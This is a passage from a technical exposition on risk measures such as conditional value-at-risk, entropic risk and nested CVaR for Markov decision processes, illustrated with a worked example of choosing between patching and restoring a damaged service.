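where v is the quantile at level 1 − t. For patching this is (0.9947% × 201.4 + 0.0053% × 11) / 1%, or about 200.4 hours.

| Worst share t | Quantile at level 1 − t | CVaR for patching |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6.95 |
| 10% | 4 | 24.8 |
| 5% | 5 | 45.2 |
| 1% | 11 | 200.4 |
| 0.5% | 139 | 338 |
| 0.1% | 460 | 659 |

At t = 100%, the CVaR of patching time is its mean, 3.98 hours. As t approaches zero, it grows without limit, because patching has no maximum time. Restoring always takes 5 hours, so its CVaR is 5 hours at every t.

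Some papers specify the tail by the share of worst outcomes, and others by the confidence level. Meggendorfer writes t for the share, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, write α. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use β for the confidence level, so their 0.99 means the worst 1%. Prashanth (2018), in *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs*, also uses α, but for the confidence level. A reader who mistakes a share of 0.01 for a confidence level averages the worst 99% of outcomes, which gives 4.01 hours for patching instead of 200.4.

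Conditional value-at-risk is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk or tail value-at-risk. Finance papers often count profits as positive, which makes the lowest numbers the worst. A specification can avoid confusion over names and signs by stating in words that the worst 1% of recoveries must take at most a set number of hours on average.

### A formula that doesn't need the quantile

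Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that CVaR is also the result of a simple minimisation:

CVaR_t(X) = min over s of { s + (1/t) × E[(X − s)⁺] }

where (X − s)⁺ is the amount by which X exceeds s, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose an operator sets aside s hours for each recovery and pays a penalty of 1/t for every hour beyond that. With t = 1%, each hour of overrun costs 100. Setting aside one more hour costs 1 and saves 100 × P(X > s), so it is worth doing as long as the chance of an overrun is above 1%. The best s is therefore the 99% quantile.

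| Hours set aside, s | s + 100 × expected overrun |
|---|---|
| 0 | 398 |
| 5 | 206.2 |
| 11 | 200.4 |
| 20 | 200.9 |
| 50 | 205.7 |
| 100 | 221.2 |

Any s gives an upper bound on CVaR, so a bound is easy to certify. If a verifier can show that the expected overrun past 20 hours is at most 1.81 hours, then the CVaR at 1% is at most 201 hours, and the verifier doesn't need to find the quantile. The first row, s = 0, gives the mean divided by t, so CVaR can never exceed that figure. Here it is 398 hours, the same as the safe budget from Markov's inequality.

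The 1999 proof assumed that the distribution has no jumps. A follow-up, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete losses, such as recovery times measured in whole hours.

### The quantile plus the time still to come

For recovery, the expected overrun has a direct meaning. A run still unfinished after n hours will overrun n by however long it has left, and a finished run contributes nothing. If n is the quantile, the minimisation formula becomes

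CVaR_t(X) = n + (1/t) × Σ p_n(s) e(s)

where p_n(s) is the chance that the system is in state s after n hours and e(s) is the mean remaining time from s. Meggendorfer derived this formula for recovery-type problems directly from the split definition. Runs longer than n average n plus their share of the remaining time, the split group contributes exactly n, and the terms in P(X > n) cancel.

In the running example, after 11 hours 0.0483% of runs still have shallow damage, with 2 hours left on average, and 0.9464% have deep damage, with 200 hours left on average. The expected remaining time over all runs is 0.000483 × 2 + 0.009464 × 200 = 1.894 hours. Dividing by the 1% tail probability gives 189.4 hours, and adding the 11-hour quantile gives a conditional value-at-risk of 200.4 hours.

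Making deep repairs ten times slower raises the 99% quantile only from 11 hours to 14, but it raises CVaR from 200 hours to about 2,000. Making them a hundred times slower raises CVaR to about 20,000 hours.

The formula can also be used to calculate conditional value-at-risk for a Markov chain. The values e(s) come from the equations for the mean. Repeatedly squaring the transition matrix gives the distribution after 1, 2, 4, 8 hours and so on, so a program can find even a quantile of millions of steps with a few dozen matrix multiplications. Meggendorfer shows that the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the size of the chain, although the numbers involved may have very many digits.

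A limit on CVaR implies other limits. If the worst 1% of recoveries average at most 10 hours, then at least 99% of recoveries finish within 10 hours, and the mean is at most 10 hours. The limit also restricts how many recoveries can be very long, because a fraction q of runs that each take a hours or more adds at least q × a / t to the average of the worst fraction t. For patching, a CVaR of 200.4 hours means that at most 0.2% of recoveries can take 1,000 hours or more, which is half the share that the mean alone allows.

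### Coherence

Mathematicians call a risk measure *coherent* if it has four properties, which Acerbi and Tasche prove for CVaR. For recovery costs, they say the following:

- If one repair never costs more than another, its CVaR is no higher.
- A fixed extra cost, such as two hours to confirm the damage, raises CVaR by exactly that amount.
- Multiplying every cost by a constant, such as a price per hour, multiplies CVaR by the same constant.
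- The CVaR of a total is at most the sum of the CVaRs of its parts.

A quantile has the first three properties but not the last, *subadditivity*. Acerbi and Tasche show this with two risky bonds that never default together. The same failure occurs in a recovery with two stages that each stall for 100 hours in 0.8% of incidents, never in the same incident, and otherwise take no time. The 99% quantile is 0 for each stage, but a stall occurs in 1.6% of incidents, so the quantile for the whole recovery is 100 hours, more than the sum of the two stages' quantiles. CVaR at 1% is 80 hours for each stage and 100 for the whole recovery, less than the sum of 160.

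The example also shows why the split matters. Prashanth defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or above the quantile, which is correct for continuous costs. Here the quantile for each stage is 0, so the average includes every outcome and comes to 0.8 hours. For the whole recovery, the average is 100 hours. Acerbi and Tasche show that this average isn't subadditive, so a specification that uses it for costs in whole units can miss a large risk.

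Because CVaR is subadditive, a specification writer can divide an allowance among teams. If detection has a CVaR of at most 3 hours at the 1% level and repair has a CVaR of at most 7 hours, the whole recovery has a CVaR of at most 10 hours, regardless of how the two stages depend on each other. An allowance for the mean can also be divided this way, and because means add exactly, none of it is lost. Dividing a CVaR allowance usually leaves some of it unused. For example, two independent patched incidents each have a CVaR of 200.4 hours, but their total has a CVaR of about 341 hours, less than the 401-hour sum.

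According to *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002), CVaR is the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution of costs and never falls below the quantile. At the 99% level, any other measure of this kind therefore gives a budget at least as large as CVaR does.

### The precedent in banking

Banks have already moved from quantiles to CVaR for some purposes. In 1999, Rockafellar and Uryasev noted that CVaR was becoming more common in insurance but was not yet standard in finance, where value-at-risk was very popular. In January 2016, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, revised its rules for trading losses. It replaced value-at-risk at the 99% level with the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes, which it calls expected shortfall, partly because value-at-risk does not measure the size of losses beyond the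 threshold.

For normally distributed losses with mean zero, the 99% quantile is 2.33 standard deviations and the average of the worst 2.5% is 2.34. The change therefore mattered mostly for portfolios with long tails. For patching, the 99% quantile is 11 hours, while the worst 2.5% of recoveries average about 85 hours.

The committee still uses value-at-risk to check banks' models against their daily results, because a supervisor only has to count how often losses exceed the forecast. An operator could similarly set a CVaR limit on the model and check the model by counting late recoveries in service. This check would be weaker than a bank's, because a bank sees a trading result every working day and an operator may see only a few serious harms a year.

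### The best policy for the tail

A policy can have the lowest mean and the lowest quantile without having the lowest CVaR. In one example by Meggendorfer, with t = 15%, one action has the lower mean and the lower quantile, but another has the lower CVaR. The first action still has the lower quantile however much its bad branch is lengthened.

The running example behaves the same way at that level. Patching has a mean of 3.98 hours and an 85% quantile of 3 hours, while for restoring both are 5 hours. But the worst 15% of patched recoveries average 17.8 hours. A designer who first minimises the quantile, then picks the best tail among the remaining policies, would choose patching. Meggendorfer observes that minimising a quantile in effect optimises the best 1 − t of the outcomes and can leave the rest very bad.

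Once a run has lasted longer than the quantile, it is certain to be among the worst cases, and only its expected remaining cost matters. From then on, the best policy can therefore be a fixed table with one action per state, although before that point the best action may depend on the cost so far. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025), which uses CVaR to plan routes for planetary rovers, describes this dependence on history as a general feature of CVaR policies.

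Meggendorfer shows that the memory required can be very large. In his example, the system repeatedly attempts a long sequence of steps, each of which may fail. At the end of each round, there is a small probability that it reaches a state with two actions, where action a is safe and action b is riskier but slightly faster on average.

The choice between a and b makes no difference for the early packets, because their runs finish before the quantile either way. For the late packets, every run is already among the worst cases, so b is better. One packet in between has some runs inside the worst fraction t and some outside. If half of the packet is inside, that half takes k + 2 steps on average with a and 2k + 1 with b, where k sets the length of the last stretch. The best policy is therefore to choose a for that packet and b afterwards.

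To do this, the policy has to keep track of which round it is in, and the number of rounds before the critical one grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. In the ten-stage repair described earlier, whose rounds succeed once in 1,024 attempts, the critical round at the 1% level is roughly the 4,700th. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, warns that history-dependent policies may be difficult to store and deploy. The gain here is also small, since the choice matters for only one packet. An operator might reasonably accept a slightly higher CVaR for a simpler policy.

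### Two algorithms

Meggendorfer gives two exact algorithms for finding the lowest possible CVaR in an MDP. Both try budgets n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, treating each as a guess at the quantile.

The first solves a linear programme for each guess. Each variable is the probability that the system is in state s after spending i and takes action a there. The constraints make probability flow between states according to the model's transition probabilities, and require that at least 1 − t of it has reached the recovered set by budget n. The programme minimises the expected remaining cost after n. Dividing the result by t and adding n gives the best CVaR for that guess. The search can stop once n exceeds the lowest CVaR found so far, because a policy's CVaR is never below its quantile.

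For the running example at t = 10%, with the restore modelled as five one-hour steps, the search runs as follows:

| Guess n | Best policy for this guess | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | None recovers in time in 90% of cases | None |
| 4 | Patch in 97% of incidents, restore in 3% | 24.5 |
| 5 | Restore | 5 |
| 6 | Search stops, since 6 is more than 5 | |

The smallest possible quantile is 4 hours, but the best CVaR comes from a policy with a quantile of 5.

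The second algorithm is a form of value iteration. Ordinary value iteration keeps one number per state, which doesn't work for CVaR because the worst cases are spread unevenly over the next states. In the running example, the worst 1% of patched recoveries include about 95% of the runs that turn out to have deep damage after the first patch and only about 0.1% of those with shallow damage. To combine the next states, the algorithm would need CVaR at the 95% level for deep damage and at the 0.1% level for shallow damage, and these levels depend on the policy.

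For each state and budget, Meggendorfer therefore computes the set of all pairs (p, E) such that some policy recovers within the budget with probability at least p and leaves an expected remaining cost of at most E. This *Pareto set* is a convex polygon, so a program only has to store its corners. With no budget left, a recovered state has the corner (100%, 0) and any other state has (0%, e(s)). To get the set for a larger budget, the program averages the next states' sets for each action, weighted by the transition probabilities, and then takes the convex hull of the results for all actions.

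With three hours left, for instance, shallow damage has the corner (87.5%, 0.25) and deep damage has (1.49%, 197). Patching from the start with four hours left therefore gives

p = 0.49505 + 0.495 × 0.875 + 0.00995 × 0.0149 = 92.8%

E = 0.495 × 0.25 + 0.00995 × 197 = 2.08 hours

Restoring gives (0%, 1), since one hour of the restore remains. The trade-off for the start is the line between these two corners, and the 24.5 hours in the table comes from the point on that line where p is 90%. With five hours left, restoring gives (100%, 0), the best possible result.

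A single run of this algorithm gives the lowest CVaR for several values of t with almost no extra computation, but one policy may not achieve all of them. Some methods add the current risk level to the state, so that each later state receives its own share of the worst cases. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives an MDP in which no single policy of this type is optimal for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75%, because it would have to take three different actions in the same state at the same current risk level.

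### Running time

Both algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, mainly because the quantile can be exponentially large. If the best CVaR is of moderate size, the linear-programming method takes polynomial time. Meggendorfer conjectures that the general problem is EXPTIME-complete, which would rule out any polynomial-time method. He also conjectures that the best policies never need to randomise.

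*On Skolem-hardness and saturation points in Markov decision processes* (2020) gives a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for a related problem, maximising the CVaR of a total weight when every policy is certain to reach the goal. The algorithm stores the weight accumulated so far in the state, up to a limit beyond which the exact weight no longer affects the choice of action.

All these results assume that no cost is negative. Piribauer and Baier show that if refunds can reduce the total, comparing the best CVaR with a limit is at least as hard as the Positivity problem. That problem asks whether a sequence in which each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones, like the Fibonacci numbers, ever drops below zero. Mathematicians have looked for a general method for decades without finding one, so a modeller whose system includes refunds should record them separately from costs.

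Prashanth's method is for systems that are too large for exact methods or that have no explicit model. It minimises the mean of one cost while keeping the CVaR of another below a limit. A program simulates recoveries, estimates the mean by averaging their costs and the CVaR with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and adjusts the policy a little at a time. Prashanth proves that the method converges, but only to a policy that no small change would improve. A very different policy may be much better, so the proof doesn't show that the method finds the best one.

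A limit on CVaR also works well alongside the mean in the running example. If the agent keeps a safe copy of the backup, it can patch a set number of times and then restore:

| Policy | Mean | CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Restore at once | 5 | 5 |
| Patch up to 5 times, then restore | 2.17 | 10 |
| Patch up to 8 times, then restore | 2.12 | 13 |
| Patch until it works | 3.98 | 200.4 |

Of these policies, the one that patches up to five times has the lowest mean among those with a CVaR of at most 10 hours. It is also the policy that earlier guaranteed the ten-hour deadline.

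### Experiments

Meggendorfer tested both algorithms at t = 10% on six models in which every step costs 1. In the four grid models, a robot must reach its charging station while avoiding a janitor who wanders semi-randomly. The other two, FireWire and WLAN, are standard models of communication protocols. The tests ran on a consumer-grade processor, with a limit of 10 GB of memory per program.

| Model | States | Mean | 90% quantile | CVaR at 10% | Time, mean only | Time, linear programmes | Time, value iteration |
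|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 8 | 11.0 | 0 s | 2 s | 0 s |
| Grid, width 8 | 3,196 | 13.1 | 16 | 17.6 | 1 s | 199 s | 2 s |
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 22 | 23.6 | 2 s | 2,373 s | 11 s |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 39 | 40.8 | 15 s | Over 1 hour | 221 s |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167 | 167.0 | 3 s | Out of memory | 3 s |
| WLAN | 87,345 | 48.0 | 61 | 62.3 | 1 s | Out of memory | 1 s |

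Value iteration took about as long as computing the mean in the two protocol models, and about 15 times as long in the largest grid. Linear programming was practical only for the smallest models.

The tails in these models are short. CVaR is at most 1.6 times the mean and at most 3 steps above the quantile. For patching at the same level, CVaR is more than 6 times the mean and about 21 hours above the quantile. Tail length affects the running time because the number of budgets the algorithm tries grows with the CVaR of the best policy. The largest grid needed about 40 rounds at more than 5 seconds each. If its best policy had a CVaR of 2,000 steps, the algorithm would take about three hours at the same speed.

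That estimate may be too pessimistic. Meggendorfer also tested a small hand-made model, with t as low as one in a million. The model is a walk along a line in which the walker can gamble on doubling its position, and the best strategy gives up the gamble as t falls. The quantile and CVaR rose steeply at the smallest values of t, but the later rounds became much faster, because by then a single strategy dominated and most Pareto sets had shrunk to one point. None of the tests combined a large model with a long tail.

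The published results also don't show how much the algorithms reduced tail risk, because they give the lowest mean and the lowest CVaR for each model but not the CVaR of the policy with the lowest mean. In the models with the shortest tails, that policy's CVaR can only be slightly higher than the lowest CVaR. Meggendorfer leaves the comparison between the two kinds of policy to future work.

### Objections

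CVaR lies between the mean and the mean divided by t, so for any t above zero it is infinite exactly when the mean is. A single type of irreversible harm, however rare, makes CVaR infinite at every level, while the quantile can stay finite. An operator can get a finite CVaR by assigning irreversible harm a fixed value, such as the cost of rebuilding the service, but that value may then determine the result. If deep damage is beyond repair and counts as 10,000 hours, the CVaR of patching at 1% is exactly 10,000 hours, because deep cases make up all of the worst 1%. For systems with irreversible harms, a separate limit on the probability of recovery is more informative.

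A heavy tail alone does no such damage if the mean is finite. With a power tail of exponent a, CVaR is about a/(a − 1) times the quantile when t is small. This ratio is 3 for the restarted jobs with an exponent of 1.5, and 11 for an exponent of 1.1. When a is close to 1, a small error in the exponent therefore changes CVaR a great deal.

This leads to a second objection, that CVaR depends on the part of the model people know least about. If deep patches succeed with probability 0.004 per hour instead of 0.005, the 1% CVaR of patching rises from 200 hours to 250, while the 99% quantile rises only from 11 to 12. Few operators have seen enough deep cases to tell 0.004 from 0.005, and this shortage of data affects estimates of CVaR more than estimates of the mean.

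The quantile is stable here only because it does not depend on how long the worst recoveries last. The mean shares CVaR's weakness to a lesser degree, because deep cases account for 2 of its 3.98 hours.

CVaR protects against some errors in the modelled probabilities. It equals the highest mean that can result from making outcomes up to 1/t times as likely as in the model, with all probabilities still adding up to 1. A limit on CVaR at 1% therefore limits the true mean even if some outcomes are 100 times as likely as modelled. In the running example, this covers the case where all damage is deep and patching takes 200 hours on average. It doesn't cover a mistake about how slow deep repairs are. Cutting their success rate tenfold makes a recovery of more than 2,000 hours over 8,000 times as likely, far beyond the factor of 100. A cautious specification would therefore compute CVaR with the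 lowest success rate that engineers can defend. At 0.002 per hour, CVaR would be about 500 hours.

The level t is also arbitrary. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 1% to 2%, and Rockafellar and Uryasev list 10%, 5% and 1% as the shares in common use. But CVaR varies continuously with t, as Acerbi and Tasche prove, while a quantile can jump. If a stage stalls for 100 hours in 0.8% of incidents and otherwise causes no delay, lowering t from 0.81% to 0.79% raises the quantile from 0 to 100 hours, but raises CVaR only from about 99 hours to 100.

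The same repair may also be the best choice over a wide range of levels. In the running example, restoring has a lower CVaR than patching for every t below 74.5%, so someone using 1% and someone using 10% would choose the same repair. If the best policy changes with t, the evaluator can show each candidate policy's CVaR over a range of levels to let the operator see at which levels the choice changes.

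## Risk measures that can be computed step by step

The algorithms for CVaR and budget probabilities choose a policy for the whole recovery, judged from the moment of harm. Many controllers instead solve the problem again as the situation changes and follow the newest solution. The new solution can contradict the old one even when the model is right and nothing unexpected has happened.

### When re-planning abandons the verified plan

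Suppose an agent spends one hour checking a corrupted service. In 90% of incidents the check also fixes the problem. In the other 10% the damage has spread, and the agent has to choose between two repairs. A rebuild takes exactly 20 hours. A shortcut takes 10 hours with probability 0.9 and 60 hours with probability 0.1, for an average of 15 hours.

| Measure | Judged | Rebuild | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
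| CVaR at 10% | At the start | 21 | 16 |
| CVaR at 10% | After a bad check | 20 | 60 |
| 95% quantile | At the start | 21 | 11 |
| 95% quantile | After a bad check | 20 | 60 |
| Chance of finishing within 20 hours | At the start | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of finishing within 20 more hours | After a bad check | 100% | 90% |

All three measures favour the shortcut at the start and the rebuild an hour later. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes are all the incidents in which the damage has spread, so CVaR depends only on their average. After a bad check, the worst 10% are only the shortcuts that go wrong. Suppose a verifier has certified a CVaR of 16 hours. If the controller re-plans after the bad check, it chooses the rebuild, and the true CVaR from the start is 21 hours.

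A risk measure is *time-consistent* if this can't happen, meaning that a plan at least as good as another in every state that could come next, with the same cost until then, is also at least as good now. The mean has this property, but quantiles and CVaR don't. Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, point out that policies optimal for a quantile or CVaR become reckless after a run of bad luck. In the example, the verified plan takes the gamble exactly when the incident has already gone badly. An operator might well prefer the re-planned choice, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

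One remedy is for the controller to store what the original plan assumed. For a 20-hour budget, it must re-plan with the 19 hours left after the check. For CVaR, it can keep the amount set aside in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, here 1 hour, and subtract the time spent. The check uses up that hour, so the controller then minimises the expected remaining time and takes the shortcut, as planned. The other remedy is to use a measure that doesn't need this memory.

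### Entropic risk

*Entropic risk* weights large costs exponentially:

ρ_g(X) = (1/g) log E[exp(gX)]

Entropic risk raises e to the power gX for each outcome, where X is the cost in hours, then averages the results, takes the logarithm, and divides by g to return to hours. The positive parameter g sets the aversion to risk. As g approaches 0, entropic risk approaches the mean, and as g grows, it approaches the largest possible cost. For small g, it is roughly the mean plus g/2 times the variance.

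The exponential of a sum is a product, and this gives entropic risk a Bellman equation of its own. Let W(s) be the smallest achievable value of E[exp(gX)] from state s, with W = 1 in the recovered set. Then

W(s) = min over actions a of exp(g c(s, a)) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′)

and the entropic risk from s is log W(s) / g. Hours already spent multiply every option by the same factor, so they can't change which option is best. The policy needs no record of them.

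With g = 0.001 in the running example, W is 1.0020 for shallow damage and 1.2498 for deep damage. Patching from the start gives

exp(0.001) × (0.49505 + 0.495 × 1.0020 + 0.00995 × 1.2498) = 1.00448

which corresponds to 4.47 hours. Restoring gives exp(0.005) = 1.00501, or 5 hours, so patching is better at this level of risk aversion. The choice changes when g reaches about 0.0017:

| g, per hour | Patching | Restoring |
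|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3.98 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 4.47 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 5.29 | 5 |
| 0.004 | 11.6 | 5 |
| 0.005 | 322 | 5 |
| 0.0051 | Infinite | 5 |

In the example with the check, the shortcut is better under entropic risk when g is below about 0.03 and the rebuild is better above that, both before and after the check.

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, prove that a fixed table with one action per state minimises the entropic risk of a total cost. Their proof assumes that every such table eventually ends the run and that the optimal risk is finite from each state. They adapt value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming to this problem. Policy iteration needs a starting policy with finite risk, which they have no practical way of finding. In the running example, the linear programme has no solution for g above 0.0050 because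 the value of the deep state is infinite, even though restoring never enters that state. The modeller would first have to remove the states that only patching can reach.

Baier and colleagues extend the result to games where an opponent controls some states, and show that neither player needs memory or randomisation. Their paper deals with rewards, and the exponential weight of a large total reward is close to zero, so their measure stays finite even if the reward is infinite with probability 1/2. Large costs get large weights instead, so any chance of never recovering makes entropic risk infinite.

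### Why the choice is so narrow

A measure is *law-invariant* if it depends only on the distribution of the total cost, not on the order in which the costs arise. The mean, quantiles, CVaR and entropic risk are all law-invariant. According to Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, entropic risk is the only non-linear summary of the total that can be decomposed step by step, as the mean can. Su and colleagues attribute this to the *tower property*, which means that the risk of a total equals the risk of its conditional risks, so a program can work backwards one step at a time.

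Even entropic risk cannot be computed step by step when the uncertainty is about the model itself, such as whether deep patches succeed with probability 0.004 or 0.005. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the transition probabilities as random and apply a risk measure to the resulting expected return, with later rewards discounted. They show that, under mild conditions, the only law-invariant measures compatible with dynamic programming are the worst case, the best case and the average. An engineer who wants something between the average and the worst case therefore has to give up either law invariance or dynamic programming.

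Entropic risk is also hard to use in practice because few people can say what g should be. Since g multiplies a cost, it has units. If a modeller switches the running example from hours to minutes and leaves g at 0.001, the effective risk aversion becomes 0.06 per hour, and the risk of patching changes from 4.47 hours to infinity. This dependence on units is why entropic risk isn't coherent. A specification that uses it has to state g together with its unit.

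### A test for slow tails

The infinite value in the table comes from deep damage. Each further hour multiplies the weight of a run by exp(g), while the chance that the run lasts that long shrinks by a factor of 0.995. The average is finite only if the product is below 1:

0.995 × exp(g) < 1, so g < −log 0.995 ≈ 0.00501

Su and colleagues derive this condition for a single state that a run leaves with a fixed probability at each step. For a larger Markov chain, they multiply each transition probability by the exponential of g times the transition's cost. The risk is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, restricted to unfinished states, is below 1.

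The largest usable g measures how fast the tail eventually declines. A limit of 0.00501 means that the chance of still being down eventually falls by about 0.5% per hour. For a heavy tail the limit is zero. In a truncated model it is always positive, but raising the cut-off reveals the problem. The table uses the restarted jobs from earlier, with an average length of 10 hours and interruptions every 15 hours:

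| Longest job allowed | Largest usable g, per hour |
|---|---|
| 30 hours | 0.014 |
| 60 hours | 0.0013 |
| 120 hours | 0.00002 |
| No limit | 0 |

The mean of these jobs, by contrast, settles at 30 hours.

The test doesn't show how likely the slow cases are. If deep damage occurred once in a billion incidents instead of once in a hundred, the limit on g would still be 0.00501. This makes the test sensitive to rare failures, but it also makes entropic risk a poor objective for a system that can fail in a rare, slow way. For any g above the limit, minimizing entropic risk rules out patching, however rare deep damage is.

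Replacing a slow recovery with a discount factor hides how the risk grows with g. Deep damage takes 200 hours to recover from on average, and a cost of 1 per hour that continues forever with a discount factor of 0.995 also totals 200. That total never varies, so its entropic risk is 200 at every g. The entropic risk of deep damage is about 400 hours at g = 0.004 and infinite when g is above the limit. Su and colleagues warn against using discounting to represent a random ending when the objective is risk-averse.

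### From entropic risk to budgets and quantiles

Marthe and colleagues use entropic risk as a computational tool for measures that people find easier to interpret. Their starting point is *Chernoff's bound*, which holds for every positive g:

P(X ≥ B) ≤ exp(−gB) × E[exp(gX)]

A program can minimise the right-hand side over both the policy and g, and so find a policy with a small guaranteed chance of reaching B. Marthe and colleagues note that the bound is more accurate for light tails. For patching, it is very weak:

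| Threshold B | True P(X ≥ B) | Markov's inequality | Best Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.61% | 4.0% | 70% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0067% | 0.40% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 hours | 0.00004% | 0.20% | 0.008% |

Markov's inequality gives the tighter limit up to about 1,200 hours, and Chernoff's bound is tighter beyond that because it captures the eventual exponential decline.

Fixing the failure probability at t and solving for the budget gives *entropic value-at-risk*, or EVaR:

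EVaR_t(X) = smallest value over g > 0 of ρ_g(X) + (1/g) log(1/t)

EVaR is coherent, doesn't require choosing g, and is never below CVaR at the same level. Su and colleagues show that a fixed table of actions also minimises EVaR for total costs. Their algorithm solves the entropic problem for a grid of values of g and keeps the best result. It can get as close to the optimum as the user wants. They test it on a small problem, in which a gambler with at most seven units of capital bets more as the risk level loosens.

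For patching, EVaR at 1% is about 1,000 hours, compared with 200 for CVaR and 11 for the 99% quantile. Keeping EVaR under a limit would therefore also keep CVaR under it, but would be five times too cautious. The two measures are equal if the agent keeps a safe copy of the backup, patches up to five times and then restores. Both are then 10 hours, because more than 1% of recoveries take the maximum time.

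Marthe and colleagues also show how to avoid loose bounds. As g varies, the optimal policy changes only at certain values, and only finitely many policies are ever optimal. They call this set of policies the *optimality front* and compute it without a fine grid of g values, by proving how far g can move before the optimal policy changes. Their theory covers recoveries with a fixed number of steps. Once a program has the front, it can evaluate each policy on the measure used in the specification.

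In the running example with a safe copy, the state has to include the number of failed patches. The front then contains nine policies, whose limits on patching before restoring range from 8 times down to 0. The agent patches up to eight times when g is close to 0, up to five times when g is between about 0.40 and 0.51, and not at all when g is above about 0.65. Each change of policy affects the action in only one state, which Marthe and colleagues show is typical. If the specification limits CVaR at 1% to 10 hours, an evaluator would find the five-patch policy by checking these nine candidates. In general, though, the best policy for CVaR is not guaranteed to be on the front.

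### Applying CVaR at every step

Another way to get time consistency is to build it in. Ahmadi, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*, apply a coherent measure to each step and nest the results. With CVaR, the Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + CVaR_t(V(s′)) ]

where s′ is the random next state. The best policy is a fixed table of actions, and a controller that solves the equation again halfway through gets the same answer. In the example with the check, nested CVaR at 10% chooses the rebuild both before and after the check.

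The resulting number is hard to interpret. For example, suppose a recovery has two stages, and each independently stalls for 10 hours with probability 10% and otherwise takes no time. The total time is 20 hours with probability 1%, 10 hours with probability 18%, and 0 otherwise.

- For ordinary CVaR at 10%, the worst tenth consists of the 1% of recoveries that take 20 hours and another 9% that take 10, so the average is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = 11 hours.
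- For nested CVaR at 10%, the second stage is worth 10 hours, because its worst tenth is the stall. The worst tenth of the first stage adds another 10, which gives 20 hours.

Nested CVaR thus treats the worst tenth of the worst tenth as if it were the worst tenth. With ten such stages, nested CVaR is 100 hours, which has a probability of one in ten billion, while ordinary CVaR is about 28 hours. With two stages, nested CVaR would be 11 hours instead of 20 if the agent learned about both stalls at the same moment, even though the distribution of the total would be the same. Because nested CVaR isn't law-invariant, a limit on it can't be translated into a statement about the worst 10% of recoveries.

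Retries make the problem worse. For shallow damage, each patch fails with probability 0.5, so the worst 1% of outcomes of each attempt are all failures. The equation becomes V = 1 + V, which has no finite solution, so nested CVaR at 1% is infinite for a repair that takes two hours on average. Repeated attempts have a finite value only if each one fails with probability less than t, which at the 1% level means succeeding more than 99% of the time.

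Ahmadi and colleagues state that the nested cost is always finite if every policy has some chance of reaching the target within a fixed number of steps. Su and colleagues refute this with a one-state example of the kind above. The proof by Ahmadi and colleagues bounds the total reweighting of outcomes by 1, but nested CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad path by up to 1/t at every step. Anyone using the method of Ahmadi and colleagues for recoveries with retries should first check that the value is finite.

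### Penalising the variance

A designer could also minimise the mean plus a factor λ times the variance, much as investors often weigh average returns against their variance. Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) show in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* that this is no easier than the tail measures. The best policy has to track the accumulated total, and deciding whether some policy can reach a given score is EXPTIME-hard. Finding the policy with the smallest variance among those with the best mean takes only polynomial time.

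The variance also counts unusually good outcomes as deviations. For rewards, Piribauer and colleagues prove that once a run has accumulated enough reward, the optimal policy must minimise the remaining reward. For costs, the equivalent is adding needless cost after a low-cost start. Suppose patching is the only repair available, and the agent can keep the service down for an extra hour whenever the first patch works. The extra hour raises the mean by 0.495 hours but lowers the variance by 2.70, since it moves the quick recoveries closer to the average. With λ = 0.2, wasting the hour therefore improves the objective.

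*Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) examines several replacements. The *semi-variance* counts only deviations on the bad side, but it doesn't solve the problem. Wasting an hour after a quick recovery raises the mean, so the slow recoveries are less far above it. In the patching example, wasting the hour still improves the score for any λ above about 0.24.

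Penalising the *mean absolute deviation*, the average distance from the mean, removes the incentive to waste time if λ is at most 1/2. Raising the mean by one hour can reduce this measure by at most two hours, so wasting time never improves the objective. However, the best policy may have to be randomised. A penalty on each hour beyond a fixed threshold removes the incentive for any λ, because wasted time can't move the threshold. The best policy is then deterministic, and Baier and colleagues compute it in pseudo-polynomial time. With the threshold held fixed, a linear penalty has the same form as the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for CVaR.

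## Estimating the tail from simulations and recovery records

The calculations so far assumed a model that a computer can store and solve. Some models have too many states for that, although a program can still simulate them one run at a time. Some operators have no model at all, only a log of past incidents. In both cases the evaluator works from a sample of recovery costs. The evaluator can use the sample to limit the budget probability or the quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution, but can't put an upper limit on the mean or CVaR unless something else limits the largest possible cost.

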